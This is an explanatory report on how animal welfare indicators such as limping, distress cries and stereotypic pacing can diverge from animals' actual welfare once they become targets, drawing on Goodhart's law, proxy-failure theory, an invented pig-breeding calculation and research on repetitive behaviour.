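# What happens when animal welfare measures become targets

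## Animal welfare, its indicators and Goodhart's law

Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal itself. Farmers, vets, zookeepers and inspectors cannot ask the animal, so they rely on indicators, which are signs used as evidence of welfare, such as a cow's limp, a bear walking the same loop of its enclosure all day, the number of chickens that die in a shed, or the level of stress hormone in a blood sample. Many indicators are now also targets, meaning that a reward, a penalty or a breeding decision depends on them. Supermarkets buy from farms that pass a welfare audit, governments cap the number of birds in a shed, and breeding companies use scores to pick the parents of the next generation. Some targets have made animals' lives better, but others have improved the indicator and left the animals' lives much as they were. Economists and social scientists had described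 that outcome in their own fields well before anyone looked for it in animal welfare.

### Three accounts of a good life for an animal

People who disagree about an animal's welfare may agree on every fact about the animal. Fraser, Weary and colleagues (1997) illustrate this in *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* with a story about two dog owners who meet on a walk. One feeds the dog low-fat food twice a day, pays for regular veterinary care and keeps it on a leash. The other's dog has burrs in its coat, eats generously but at odd hours and has never worn a collar, and cars killed that owner's previous two dogs. Each owner feels sorry for the other's dog. The paper sorts the common views of animal welfare into three groups.

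On the first view, welfare is health and functioning, which includes normal growth and freedom from disease and injury. Many farmers and vets think this way. In the strictest version, the animal scientist John McGlone held that welfare is poor only when an animal's physiology is so disturbed that survival or reproduction suffers. Pain and fear would then matter only if they threatened health, though they are much of what worried the public in the first place. Anyone who defines welfare by functioning also has to decide at what point harm begins. A cold animal, for example, first adjusts its blood flow, then feels cold and looks for warmth, and eventually loses some of its resistance to infection.

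The second view centres on feelings and holds that a good life includes ordinary pleasures and is free of intense or prolonged pain, fear and hunger. Ian Duncan, a leading defender of this view, argued that nothing affects an animal's welfare unless it affects how the animal feels. Fraser and colleagues respond with the example of a smoker whose cigarettes give him pleasure and relief now but cause lung damage that may not hurt for years. A strict feelings account might force us to say that smoking is bad for his health but good for his welfare.

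The third view, natural living, holds that an animal should be able to use the adaptations of its species. Fraser and colleagues suggest that a pig's nature consists of conditional rules, such as huddling if cold, and that the pig should be able to follow them when the occasion comes. This is a better reading than that of some early advocates, who wanted animals to perform every behaviour in their repertoire. That cannot be right, because piglets huddle when cold, pant when hot and call out in distress when isolated, and a pen that drew out all of these behaviours would be a miserable place. Even on the better reading, animals in natural surroundings suffer and fall ill. *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* reports that some advocates value natural behaviour because it is pleasurable and helps the body to function, while others seem to think a natural life is good in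 itself.

The three views often agree. A chronically starved animal, for example, does badly on all of them. They disagree about animals whose adaptations no longer fit their surroundings. A calf that drinks from a bucket gets enough milk and grows well, yet may feel a strong and frustrated desire to suck. A pig in polluted air may develop lung damage without appearing to notice. These cases are evidence against M. R. Baxter's 1983 proposal that productivity should reflect how animals feel. Baxter reasoned that feelings evolved to make animals do what keeps them fit, and that fitness corresponds roughly to farm productivity. But animals can keep a strong motive after they no longer need to act on it. A sow in a bare pen grows restless before she gives birth, probably because she is strongly driven to build a nest, though her piglets will survive without one and the farm's output will not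 change.

Whoever picks an indicator therefore also picks an account of welfare, often without noticing. *Assessing animal welfare at the farm and group level* compares this to a hearing on the pesticide Alachlor, where company scientists called the product safe and regulatory scientists argued the opposite. Both sides tended to see the dispute as technical, but a later analysis traced it mainly to different value assumptions. The accounts of welfare diverge, and Fraser warns in *Understanding animal welfare* that single-minded pursuit of one can leave an animal badly off by the others. This can happen even with perfect measurement, so it is a separate problem from the effect of targets on indicators.

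From here on, "welfare" means how an animal's life feels to it over time, unless otherwise stated. This report focuses on feelings because nobody can inspect them directly, so misleading indicators of them are the hardest to catch. Fraser and colleagues would think this definition too narrow.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Scientists use a few species as an indicator of biodiversity because counting everything would cost too much. They could in principle do the full count once and check the indicator against it. The philosopher Heather Browning (2023) points out in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* that indicators of animal feelings cannot be checked this way. She calls these feelings a "hidden" target because researchers can record changes in the indicators but can never measure the feelings themselves for comparison.

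Some indicators of animal welfare measure possible causes of how an animal feels, and others measure effects. A resource-based measure records what people give the animal, such as the floor space per hen. Floor space is easy to verify with a tape measure and may affect how a hen feels, but it doesn't show whether a particular hen feels better for having it. An animal-based measure records something about the animals themselves, such as the share of cows in a herd that limp. A limp is an effect of pain, so it is more direct evidence of how a cow feels, but it depends on the cow showing her pain, and cows may differ in how much they do. Some animal-based measures record causes instead. For example, a vet finds a sore hoof by examining the cow, but the sore is a cause of her pain.

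Browning's procedure for testing an indicator starts from a plausible assumption about a cause, such as that a tamarin finds the sight of a bird of prey unpleasant. The researcher changes the cause and looks for a matching change in a possible effect, such as a call or a hormone level. If the two change together and the assumption is true, the effect is evidence of the feeling. To avoid relying on a single assumption, the researcher repeats the test with other assumed causes, such as withholding food or giving a drug with known effects on mood. If the indicator were worthless, the tests would be very unlikely to agree, because each could go wrong in a different way.

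This evidence is decent, and probably as good as evidence on this subject can be, but it comes from trials in which nobody stood to gain from a low reading.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply. Until then it had kept a fairly steady relation to incomes and interest rates, but those relations broke down. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock, the property crash and the inflation of 1973–74, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the series the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 he stated as a rule that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He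 meant it as a throwaway line, but the observation behind it has some force because the series that nobody had targeted went through the same turmoil and served as a rough comparison.

Goodhart's law concerns a relation between two quantities, which can break down without anyone being dishonest. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such relations are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when people collected the data. If the institutions change, for instance by rewarding one of the quantities, the relation found in the old data may no longer hold.

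The American social scientist Donald Campbell had been developing a similar idea about social policy. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* in Hungary in May 1974, and Dartmouth College issued the paper in 1976. Campbell claimed that the more weight a society gives to a number when making decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number and the more its use distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that a police force solves. Some forces under pressure to raise it delayed recording complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These confessions inflated the clearance rate and undermined justice. Campbell took the evidence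 seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes not from Goodhart but from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on British university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had already given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, the "2.1". The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

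Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that increasingly broad use has perhaps made the term ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably had the idea first. The differences between versions have practical consequences for animals, for example in a scheme that scores dairy farms on limping. On Goodhart's version, the correlation between limping and pain, observed in herds whose farmers had no stake in the score, may weaken once farmers benefit from a good score. Campbell would look for limping cows recorded as sound, and also for changes in how farmers treat their herds. On Strathern's version, the measure has failed once every farm reaches the top grade, because an inspector can no longer use it to tell good farms from ordinary ones.

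But every farm might reach the top grade because farmers had cured their cows. The measure could then no longer rank farms, but the scheme would have succeeded. The short version of Goodhart's law is therefore a poor guide to whether a target has harmed animals or helped them. This report uses "Goodhart effect" more narrowly, to mean that pressure to improve an indicator has weakened its link to what it stood for.

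### Proxy failure without cheats

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) offers a common description of such cases, which it calls proxy failure. A regulator is anything that pursues a goal by giving feedback to agents, which can be people or things. The goal is the state of affairs the regulator is trying to bring about, and the proxy is an output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate it. "Failure" is meant as in "market failure", which implies divergence but not necessarily collapse.

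Their opening example involves a lot of cheating. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats for the bounty. But the same pattern also occurs without any intent. Female fish of some species prefer redder males, whose colour normally comes from carotenoid pigments and is often taken as a sign of fitness. Males of some species have evolved a way to make other red pigments, which may take fewer resources to produce. This happened because redder males left more offspring, whatever the source of their colour.

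Regulators would do better to reward the goal itself, but they rarely can, because they cannot observe it directly, cannot foresee everything that agents might do, and must rank their options on a single scale to choose among them. An inspector who has to grade forty farms and cannot directly observe what a cow feels faces all three problems.

Two invented cases, both ordinary, show the parts at work in the care of animals.

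| Part | Farm inspection | Breeding programme |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A body that certifies dairy farms | A pig-breeding company |
| Goal | Cows that live with little pain | Pigs that feel less fear when people handle them |
| Proxy | Share of cows that limp on the day of the visit | Number of cries in a standard handling test |
| Agents | Farmers | The pigs under test |
| Feedback | A certificate and a better price for milk | A place among the parents of the next generation |

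According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when the feedback matters to the agents and they can move the proxy without moving the goal to the same extent. In the dairy case, the certifier hopes to encourage softer floors and regular hoof care, which reduce both limping and pain. Treating infected udders also reduces pain but does little for the limping score. Selling limping cows a few weeks before the visit improves the score but does nothing about the pain they have already had. Suppose a conscientious farmer with a fixed number of working hours reads the scoresheet, spends more time on hooves and less on udders, and sells his worst walkers a little sooner than he used to. He has acted honestly and within the rules, and has responded to the score as the certifier wanted. Whether his herd is in less pain than before depends on whether the extra hoof care prevents more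 pain than the lost udder care did.

In the breeding case, the agents do not even respond. One pig may be quiet in the test because it is less afraid, while another is as afraid as its littermates but cries less. The second pig differs in expression, meaning how readily a state shows in behaviour or body. The test gives both pigs the same score, and the company breeds from both. If fearfulness and readiness to cry are both heritable, each generation will be quieter than the last, through some mixture of less fear and less crying when afraid. Nobody chose that mixture, and the test cannot separate the two causes. The breeder may sincerely want calmer pigs and have good reason to think she is getting them.

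The scheme has its soft spots. Its general claim, that the more causal routes a system contains, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to reach the goal, is a hypothesis which John and colleagues say still needs rigorous testing. They are also clear that pressure towards failure need not end in failure. A proxy with a tight causal tie to the goal may hold, and some proxies stay informative even while everybody's scores climb. (Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, have since applied the scheme to welfare science itself, with stress markers as the proxy.)

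On this account, pressure on the regulator tends to keep a proxy accurate. A company that pays its sales staff for the wrong thing loses money, and sooner or later it changes the bonus or goes under. It is hard to see what would put similar pressure on the certifier or the breeding company in the two cases above. The certifier's income depends on farmers who want the certificate and on shoppers who trust it, but the shoppers see only the label on the milk and not the cow. The breeding company's customers want pigs that are easy to handle, and a frightened pig that keeps quiet may suit them nearly as well as a calm one.

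## How pressure on an indicator separates it from welfare

A calm pig and a frightened pig that keeps quiet get the same score in a handling test, so a score can improve in more than one way. In an invented example, a dog shelter's funders pay for quiet kennels and judge quiet by counting barks. The manager can house the dogs in well-matched pairs, which makes them less lonely, so they bark less. He can fit collars that punish barking, which leave the dogs at least as lonely as before. Or he can move the count to the hour after feeding, when most of the dogs are asleep. Pairing changes the animals' state, the collars change how much of it they show, and the new hour changes what the funders count. These three routes cover every case, because a reading depends on how the animals are, how much of that they show and how people record it. One action can also combine routes. For example, giving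 a lame cow a painkiller on the morning of an inspection relieves her for only that day but improves the farm's record for the whole year.

Even the change the funders hoped for in the dogs' state may not mean better welfare, since most indicators reflect only part of how an animal feels. Browning and Veit argue that welfare science made the mistake of treating stress as if it were the whole of welfare. Its founders wanted to be taken seriously as scientists when talk of animal minds seemed unscientific, so they chose heart rate and stress hormones, which they could measure without mentioning feelings. An animal can have low stress and few pleasures, and Browning and Veit blame the focus on stress for part of the field's long neglect of pleasure. This is their interpretation of the field's history, and they give no data on how much the neglect harmed animals.

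### Four ways the link can weaken

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law describe why an indicator diverges from a goal. Each variant can involve more than one of the three routes. The animal examples here are illustrations, not reported cases.

The regressional variant occurs whenever someone selects on an inexact indicator. A breeder who keeps the quietest tenth of her piglets will keep some that are calm, some that are afraid but slow to cry, and some that happened to be drowsy that day. She has selected on state, expression and the circumstances of the count. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because no indicator is exact. It is also the mildest, because if the errors are unrelated to fear, the piglets she keeps are still calmer on average than the rest, though less calm than their scores suggest.

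In the extremal variant, selection reaches readings so unusual that the old relation between the indicator and welfare no longer holds. Among ordinary piglets, fewer cries may well mean less distress, but the quietest piglet in the shed may be too weak to cry. Sometimes, as with the weak piglet, the relation itself changes beyond a certain point. In other cases, a researcher has fitted too simple a curve to data from ordinary animals, and its errors matter only at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and adds that a sharp change at the extreme is harder to anticipate.

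The causal variant arises when somebody acts on the system instead of only choosing from it. Suppose that frightened calves have more stress hormone in their blood, and a farm gives them a drug that blocks its production. The readings fall, but the calves are as frightened as before, because the drug acts on a step between the fear and the blood sample. A manager could also rewrite the hormone records, which are the last step between the fear and the reported figure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

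Adversarial cases involve a second party with aims of its own. Suppose a buyer wants a horse that is free of pain and chooses by how evenly it trots. A dealer who knows this buys lame horses that trot evenly on soft ground and shows them there. At his yard, an even trot is a less reliable sign of a sound horse than among horses generally. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from "cobra effects", in which the regulator's own reward creates the motive, as when a certifier's price premium gives a farmer a reason to sell limping cows before a visit. The adversarial category is defined by who applies the pressure, and the damage can take any of the other three forms.

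The categories overlap, and it is not very important to assign a real case to exactly one of them. They do matter when choosing a remedy. An unannounced visit may catch a farmer who prepares for inspections, but it would not help with the breeder's drowsy piglets, because no one there is preparing for inspections.

### Less informative, no better, or worse

People use "Goodhart's law" for three outcomes that are very different for the animals. The indicator may become less informative, welfare may stop rising, or welfare may fall.

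The first can happen without the other two, as when every dairy farm reaches the top grade by curing its cows. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one way this happens, in which someone intervenes on a cause that the indicator and welfare share. Suppose dry bedding prevents foot sores in chickens and makes the birds more comfortable. Once every farm has it, the remaining differences in foot sores come mostly from other things, such as body weight, so an inspector learns less about comfort from counting sores.

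Two mathematical papers treat an indicator's reading as the goal plus an error and examine what happens to the goal as selection favours higher readings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when selecting for still higher readings no longer improves the goal, and strong when it makes the goal worse. In one of their examples, the goal has an upper limit but the errors do not. The goal improves at first and then levels off, because the top candidates are already about as good as possible and higher readings reflect only larger upward errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the indicator becomes uninformative among the highest scorers but the goal still rises to its maximum.

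The outcome depends largely on how common very large errors are. Suppose a thousand dairy farms have lameness scores that are mostly accurate, but three farms moved all their lame cows to another site on the morning of the visit. Almost all of the best hundred scores belong to good farms, but the best five may include all three farms that cheated. A supermarket that buys only from the top five could therefore have worse cow welfare among its suppliers than one that buys from the top hundred. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a similar pattern can arise without cheating, when errors are independent of the goal but extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. For such heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the indicator and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to pick fewer than about the top 49%, and picking the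 top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They find only a very weak effect when errors follow the bell curve.

These limits depend on the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that case, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when extreme errors are *less* common. Nobody has measured the distribution of errors for most welfare indicators, so the papers are more useful for showing what can happen than for setting a limit on any real scheme.

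"Welfare falls" can mean that welfare is lower than it would otherwise have been, or that it is lower than before anyone set a target. In the first sense, the supermarket with five suppliers does worse than it would have with a hundred, but its cows may still be better off than cows on an average farm. A simple breeding programme can cause the second kind of fall.

### A breeding calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company handles each of its pigs in a standard way and scores the pig's visible distress, D, as a sum:

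D = A + B + E

A is the pig's inherited tendency to feel distress, and B is its inherited readiness to show it. E covers everything a pig does not pass on, such as its past treatment, its pen and its luck on the day. The variance, which measures how widely the pigs differ, is 1 for A, 3 for B and 6 for E. Pigs therefore inherit larger differences in how readily they show distress than in how much they feel. The company breeds from the calmest-looking 20% of each sex.

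Suppose first that A and B are independent.

1. The variances add up, so D has a variance of 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. Its standard deviation is the square root of 10, about 3.16.
2. The selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents differ from the average. For the best 20% it is 1.4, according to Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a table in an online textbook on animal breeding. The parents' scores are therefore 1.4 × 3.16 = 4.43 units below average.
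3. On average, A accounts for one tenth of that difference, B for three tenths and E for six tenths, in line with their shares of the variance. The offspring inherit the parts due to A and B.
4. In the next generation A is lower by 0.44, B by 1.33 and the score by 1.77.

The pigs do feel less distress, but three quarters of the improvement in the score is a reduced readiness to show it.

Now suppose instead that A and B have a genetic covariance of −1.5, meaning that pigs which inherit a tendency to feel more distress also tend to inherit a tendency to show less. This might happen if some pigs freeze when handled instead of struggling, and the ones that freeze are the more frightened. The variance of D now includes twice the covariance, so it is 1 + 3 − 3 + 6 = 7, and the standard deviation is 2.65. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, a set of notes on quantitative genetics, gives the rule for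 a trait that changes because breeders selected a different one. For a company that picks low scores, it comes to this:

change in A = −1.4 × (genetic covariance of A with D) ÷ (standard deviation of D)

The covariance of A with D is A's own variance plus its covariance with B, or 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A therefore changes by −1.4 × (−0.5) ÷ 2.65 = +0.26, and the same steps give a fall of 0.79 in B. The score improves by 0.53 even though the new generation feels more distress than the herd it came from.

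The table compares these two herds with two others. In the "uniform" herd, the pigs have no inherited differences in how readily they show distress, and in the "balanced" herd, the covariance is −1.

| Invented herd | Variance of B | Covariance of A and B | Change in visible distress (D) | Change in felt distress (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Independent | 3 | 0 | −1.77 | −0.44 |
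| Balanced | 3 | −1 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Opposed | 3 | −1.5 | −0.53 | +0.26 |

A breeding company that recorded only the scores could not tell the uniform herd from the opposed herd, even though felt distress falls in one and rises in the other. In both herds, the scores have a variance of 7, one seventh of that variance is heritable, and visible distress falls by 0.53 in a generation. Better statistics on the same scores would not reveal the difference, so the company would need some other evidence about fear.

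### Why a validated test may not help

A correlation between crying and fear in living pigs doesn't show how selecting on crying would change fear in their offspring, because that depends on what the pigs pass on. Walsh illustrates this for students with two correlated traits. Breeders select on one, and the chosen parents are 5 units above average on the other, which has a heritability of 0.3. The second trait could rise, fall or stay the same in the offspring, depending on the genetic correlation, so breeders can't predict a 1.5-unit increase by multiplying 0.3 by 5.

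Suppose that in the opposed herd, 2 of the 6 units of variance in E come from rough or gentle treatment in the past, which makes some pigs more afraid than others of the same breeding. A pig's current fear then depends on both A and its past treatment. Fear and visible distress would have a correlation of about +0.33, so a validation study of reasonable size would find that the test works. The quiet pigs chosen as parents would be less afraid than average by 0.79 units, but only because they had been treated more gently, and they cannot pass that on. Their offspring, raised under the same mix of treatment as the original herd, would be more afraid than that herd by 0.26 units. Browning's procedure of repeated tests is sound for its own purpose but would not reveal this, because it checks whether the indicator tracks the feeling in a given group of animals, as it does in this herd.

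The opposed herd may be unlikely in practice, because it needs a very strong genetic correlation of −0.87 between feeling distress and showing it. Felt distress starts to rise once the correlation goes below about −0.58, but even that is a strong correlation. Only breeding experiments can establish what the correlation is in real animals.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers a single generation, and selection changes the variances it depends on. Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, describes how this happens when breeders select on a sum. A pig with a high A gets into the breeding group only if something else in its score is low, often B, so the selected parents have a negative covariance between A and B even if the herd they came from had none. By Dekkers's formulas, felt distress in the independent herd falls by 0.39 in the second generation instead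 of 0.44, and the fall per generation later settles at about 0.36. The score also improves more slowly, and felt distress keeps its one-quarter share of the improvement. In this benign outcome, the correlation between A and the score drops from 0.32 to 0.28 after one generation, so the indicator becomes a little less informative, but the pigs still gain.

Selection of this kind therefore slows progress in the independent herd but doesn't turn it into harm, at least over a few generations. Walsh explains in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (2016) that the original variances have essentially no power to predict the long-term response once selection has substantially changed how common particular gene variants are.

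A more serious problem is that the model adds readiness to distress, when multiplying them might be more realistic. In a sum, one extra unit of felt distress always adds one unit to the score, however reluctant the pig is to show it. If readiness instead multiplies distress, halving it also halves the visible difference between a calm pig and a frightened one. Selecting for less fear would then become harder with each quieter generation, and if the pigs never cried, the breeder could not tell which were less afraid. The additive model cannot represent such a herd, so it probably makes the breeding programme look better than it would be in the long run.

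The model also doesn't account for changes in how the pigs are tested. If the company's staff learn to handle them more gently during the test, every score improves even though breeding has not made the pigs calmer.

### When pressure does no harm

Pressure on an indicator is harmless when the people or animals under pressure can change it only by improving welfare. The uniform herd is the clearest case, because each unit of improvement in the score means one unit less distress.

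Animals can also gain under looser conditions. Felt distress rises only if the covariance between A and B is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of A. The magnitude of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If B had a variance of 0.8 instead of 3, and A's variance were 1, the covariance could not go below −0.89, so felt distress would have to fall. Breeding from the quiet pigs therefore reduces felt distress at least slightly whenever pigs' inherited differences in showing distress vary less than their inherited differences in feeling it, whatever the genetic correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a matching result for selection in general. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising with the reading as long as the goal varies more than the error. Nobody can measure the variance of felt distress directly, so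 a breeder would have to argue from indirect evidence that this condition holds.

Even when the animals benefit, people can undo the benefit by taking the score at face value. In the independent herd, the pigs look 1.77 units calmer and feel 0.44 units less distress. Suppose the company concludes that pigs this calm can cope with more crowded pens, and the crowding adds one unit of distress. Judged by the score, the pigs still seem clearly better off than the company's original herd, but they feel 0.56 units more distress.

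## What repetitive behaviour does and does not show about welfare

Abnormal repetitive behaviour is one of the welfare indicators that scientists have studied and debated most. The term covers odd, repeated and seemingly pointless activities. A caged tiger paces the same track along its fence, a sow in a narrow stall chews on nothing until her saliva froths, and a parrot plucks out its own feathers. The pacing and chewing are called stereotypic behaviours, or stereotypies. In *Can't stop, won't stop*, Mason and Latham (2004) estimated that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals perform them. Researchers routinely count repetitive behaviour to assess welfare, and people who draft guidelines and laws on keeping pigs also use those counts. But a lower count does not always mean better welfare.

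### How the behaviour arises

*Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours* (Mason and Kitchenham, 2025) describes two ways that poor conditions produce these behaviours. The review is a preprint, posted in December 2025 without peer review. It is not independent of the 2004 paper, which Georgia Mason also co-wrote.

One cause of repetitive behaviour is frustration. A captive animal with an urge to do something that its surroundings prevent may go through the motions without the usual object, begin the action and break off, or switch to something that seems irrelevant, such as grooming. Piglets weaned too early rub their snouts against other piglets' bellies, with movements like those that massage an udder, and the younger they were at weaning, the more they do it. Gerbils without a burrow dig repeatedly in the corners of the cage. If the substitute behaviour brings some relief,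 the animal has a reason to repeat it, and in a small, unchanging cage it easily becomes a routine.

The other route to repetitive behaviour is a change in how the brain controls actions. Loops of nerve cells connect the cortex to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and normally help an animal select one action and suppress others. A barren or isolated upbringing can alter how these loops develop, and prolonged distress can alter how they work. The animal then has trouble suppressing inappropriate actions or stopping habitual ones.

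Both routes can operate in the same animal, but a count of the behaviour means something different for each. Pacing that comes only from frustration should decline once the animal gets what it wants, while pacing that comes from altered brain circuits may continue in a much better enclosure. The circuits also vary between animals because of genes, drugs, events before birth and other factors that may have nothing to do with how the animals feel.

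### Bad places and badly-off individuals

Mason and Latham tallied the results of published studies. In about 68% of the studies where one of two ways of treating animals produced more stereotypy, it also produced other signs of poor welfare. Mason and Kitchenham give the number of studies as 196.

The pattern reversed among animals living under the same conditions. In 54 of 90 studies (60%), individuals with more stereotypy seemed better off than those with less, or an animal seemed better off while performing it. Twenty studies found the opposite, and 16 found no apparent relation. The 2025 review relies on the same counts and adds later examples of both patterns.

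An invented example shows how both results can be true. Ten sows live in bare stalls. Five bite the bars and have a distress level of 6 on a perfectly accurate scale, while the other five stand inert and have a level of 8. Another ten sows live on straw, where none bite the bars and the level is 3. Average distress is 7 in the stalls and 3 on the straw, so the housing with bar-biting is worse. Within the stalls, though, the biters are less distressed than the inert sows. If the farmer sells the biters, bar-biting on the farm falls to zero, but average distress in the stalls rises from 7 to 8.

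Some real animals resemble the inert sows. In 1991 Schouten and Wiepkema reported that, among sows of similar age and breeding in identical stalls, those that chewed chains and licked more had lower average heart rates. Fureix and colleagues (2016) found that laboratory mice with little repetitive behaviour floated more in a swimming test, which researchers treat as a sign of helplessness.

These tallies are crude. They give a small study the same weight as a large one, ignore the size of each effect, and depend on the other welfare measures being sound. The evidence is better for comparisons between places. In studies of farmed mink, larger improvements to the cage roughly went with larger reductions in pacing and similar behaviour. Adding only a ball and a chewing chain did not reduce it. Suspended tunnels together with chewing objects roughly halved it, as did running wheels. Climbing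 structures and large cages full of things that mink like cut it by three quarters or more. Cait and colleagues (2022) found in a meta-analysis that conventional laboratory cages, which promote repetitive behaviour in rodents, also increase illness and death.

### Whether the behaviour helps animals cope

One explanation for the better-off bar-biters is that biting makes them feel better. Mason and Latham suggested two ways this could work. In "do-it-yourself enrichment", the animal gets some of the benefit of a natural behaviour by performing a substitute for it. In "mantra effects", the repetition itself is soothing. Some evidence supports the general idea. Sucking on something that gives no milk helps lower a calf's heart rate, and some people who compulsively pull out their hair describe it as a relief.

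The animal behaviour scientist Marian Dawkins concluded in 2021 that stereotypy is not a valid sign of welfare on its own. She accepted that some stereotypies indicate poor welfare, but wrote that others help the animal cope and are "no more indicative of poor welfare than a chicken drinking".

Mason and Kitchenham reply that animals may well get some relief, but that the evidence is weak because most of it consists of correlations between individuals. The animals that feel worst may hide or sit still, which leaves them less time to pace. Pacing would then correlate with better welfare even if it brought no relief. Temperament could produce the same pattern if bold animals tend to respond to bad conditions with repetitive activity and timid ones with stillness.

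Mason and Kitchenham also argue that any relief animals get from repetitive behaviour must be incomplete. If bar-biting fully made up for a bare stall, a sow should not care whether she lived there or somewhere better, and animals in bare housing should be as healthy as others. Most studies find that animals prefer the better housing and show other signs of poor welfare without it. One exception is Cooper and Nicol (1991), who found that bank voles in barren cages became indifferent to a more natural enclosure as their repetitive behaviour developed, but nobody has replicated the result. Mason and Kitchenham add that no one would claim that pacing a cell makes prison harmless, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are still more anxious than other people despite their rituals.

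They acknowledge a gap in this reply. Strictly, the coping hypothesis predicts indifference and good health only in the animals that perform the behaviour, and the studies typically did not separate those animals from their cage-mates. Until someone does, the case against complete coping depends partly on the analogy with people.

The practical disagreement is narrower than the remark about the chicken suggests, since Mason and Latham had also advised against using stereotypy as the only measure. It is about how to interpret, say, a kennel where many dogs have started to spin in circles. Dawkins would want other evidence before calling the dogs' welfare poor. Mason and Kitchenham would infer that the kennel has caused prolonged distress, even if spinning relieves some of it. The coping hypothesis is a reason for more caution in setting a target, because stopping the behaviour without removing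 its cause may also take away the animal's relief.

### False nulls

In *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, Mason (2026) calls an indicator responsive if it changes when welfare changes, and selective if it does not change for other reasons. Mason and Kitchenham apply five tests of validity to repetitive behaviour and find its selectivity fairly good but its responsiveness poor. It often gives false nulls, showing no problem when welfare is poor.

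Even terrible conditions do not produce repetitive behaviour in everyone. In Romanian orphanages under the Ceaușescu regime, where neglect was extreme, between 50% and 80% of children rocked back and forth or shifted from foot to foot. The children who developed no such behaviour were no less anxious and no healthier than the others.

Mason and Kitchenham propose several causes of false nulls. The most troublesome for an inspector is that many animals respond to bad conditions by becoming inactive. Chosy, Wilson and Santymire (2014) studied zoo animals of the cat family during construction near their enclosures. The noise raised the animals' stress markers and made them hide more, but their pacing fell sharply. A keeper who recorded only pacing would have concluded that the construction was good for them. For an hour a day for a week, Bildsøe, Heller and Jeppesen (1991) shut mink in a tiny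 catching cage, which mink avoid if they can. Their repetitive behaviour fell to very low levels, and they became far less active.

Inactivity can also hide a difference in repetitive behaviour between two enclosures. Brummer, Gese and Shivik (2010) saw coyotes performing repetitive behaviour in 8–9% of observations in small kennels and 6–7% in large enclosures, which looks like almost no difference. But the coyotes were less active in the kennels, where repetitive behaviour took up 17–19% of their active time, compared with 8–10% in the large enclosures. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the coyotes were active a little under half the time in the kennels and more than two thirds of the time in the enclosures.

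Bad experiences may also have to build up to a threshold before the behaviour appears, and once it is common, further bad experiences may not increase it. Laurence and colleagues (2014) found both effects in Japanese quail. Some birds lived in bare cages, some went through a series of unpredictable stresses, and some had both. After one week, neither treatment had much effect on its own, but the combination increased repetitive behaviour. After two weeks, either treatment alone produced a high level, and the combination no longer seemed to add anything. An inspector relying on this behaviour would have missed the birds with a single problem in the first week, and in the second could not have told them from the birds with two. An animal has limited time and energy for pacing, so its distress may keep increasing after its pacing has levelled off.

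Some animals inherit a resistance to repetitive behaviour. Cabib and Bonaventura (1997) restricted the food of two common laboratory strains of mice, C57Bl/6 and DBA/2. Within days the DBA/2 mice were repeatedly jumping and climbing at the cage lid. The C57Bl/6 mice lost just as much weight but did little of this. Later work traced part of the difference to the frontal cortex. In C57Bl/6 mice under stress, it restrains the activity in the basal ganglia of dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps to drive repetitive movement. This restraint is weaker in DBA mice. Their low level of repetitive behaviour does not show that the C57Bl/6 mice were contented, because they respond to the same treatment by becoming inactive. Closely related species can differ in a similar way. Isolated rhesus monkeys often rock or pace, whereas isolated cynomolgus monkeys tend to sit slumped and still.

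Upbringing can have a similar effect. African striped mice that grew up in the wild perform almost no repetitive behaviour when researchers put them in laboratory cages, probably because their brains developed more normally. However, they hide more and seem more fearful than mice born in captivity.

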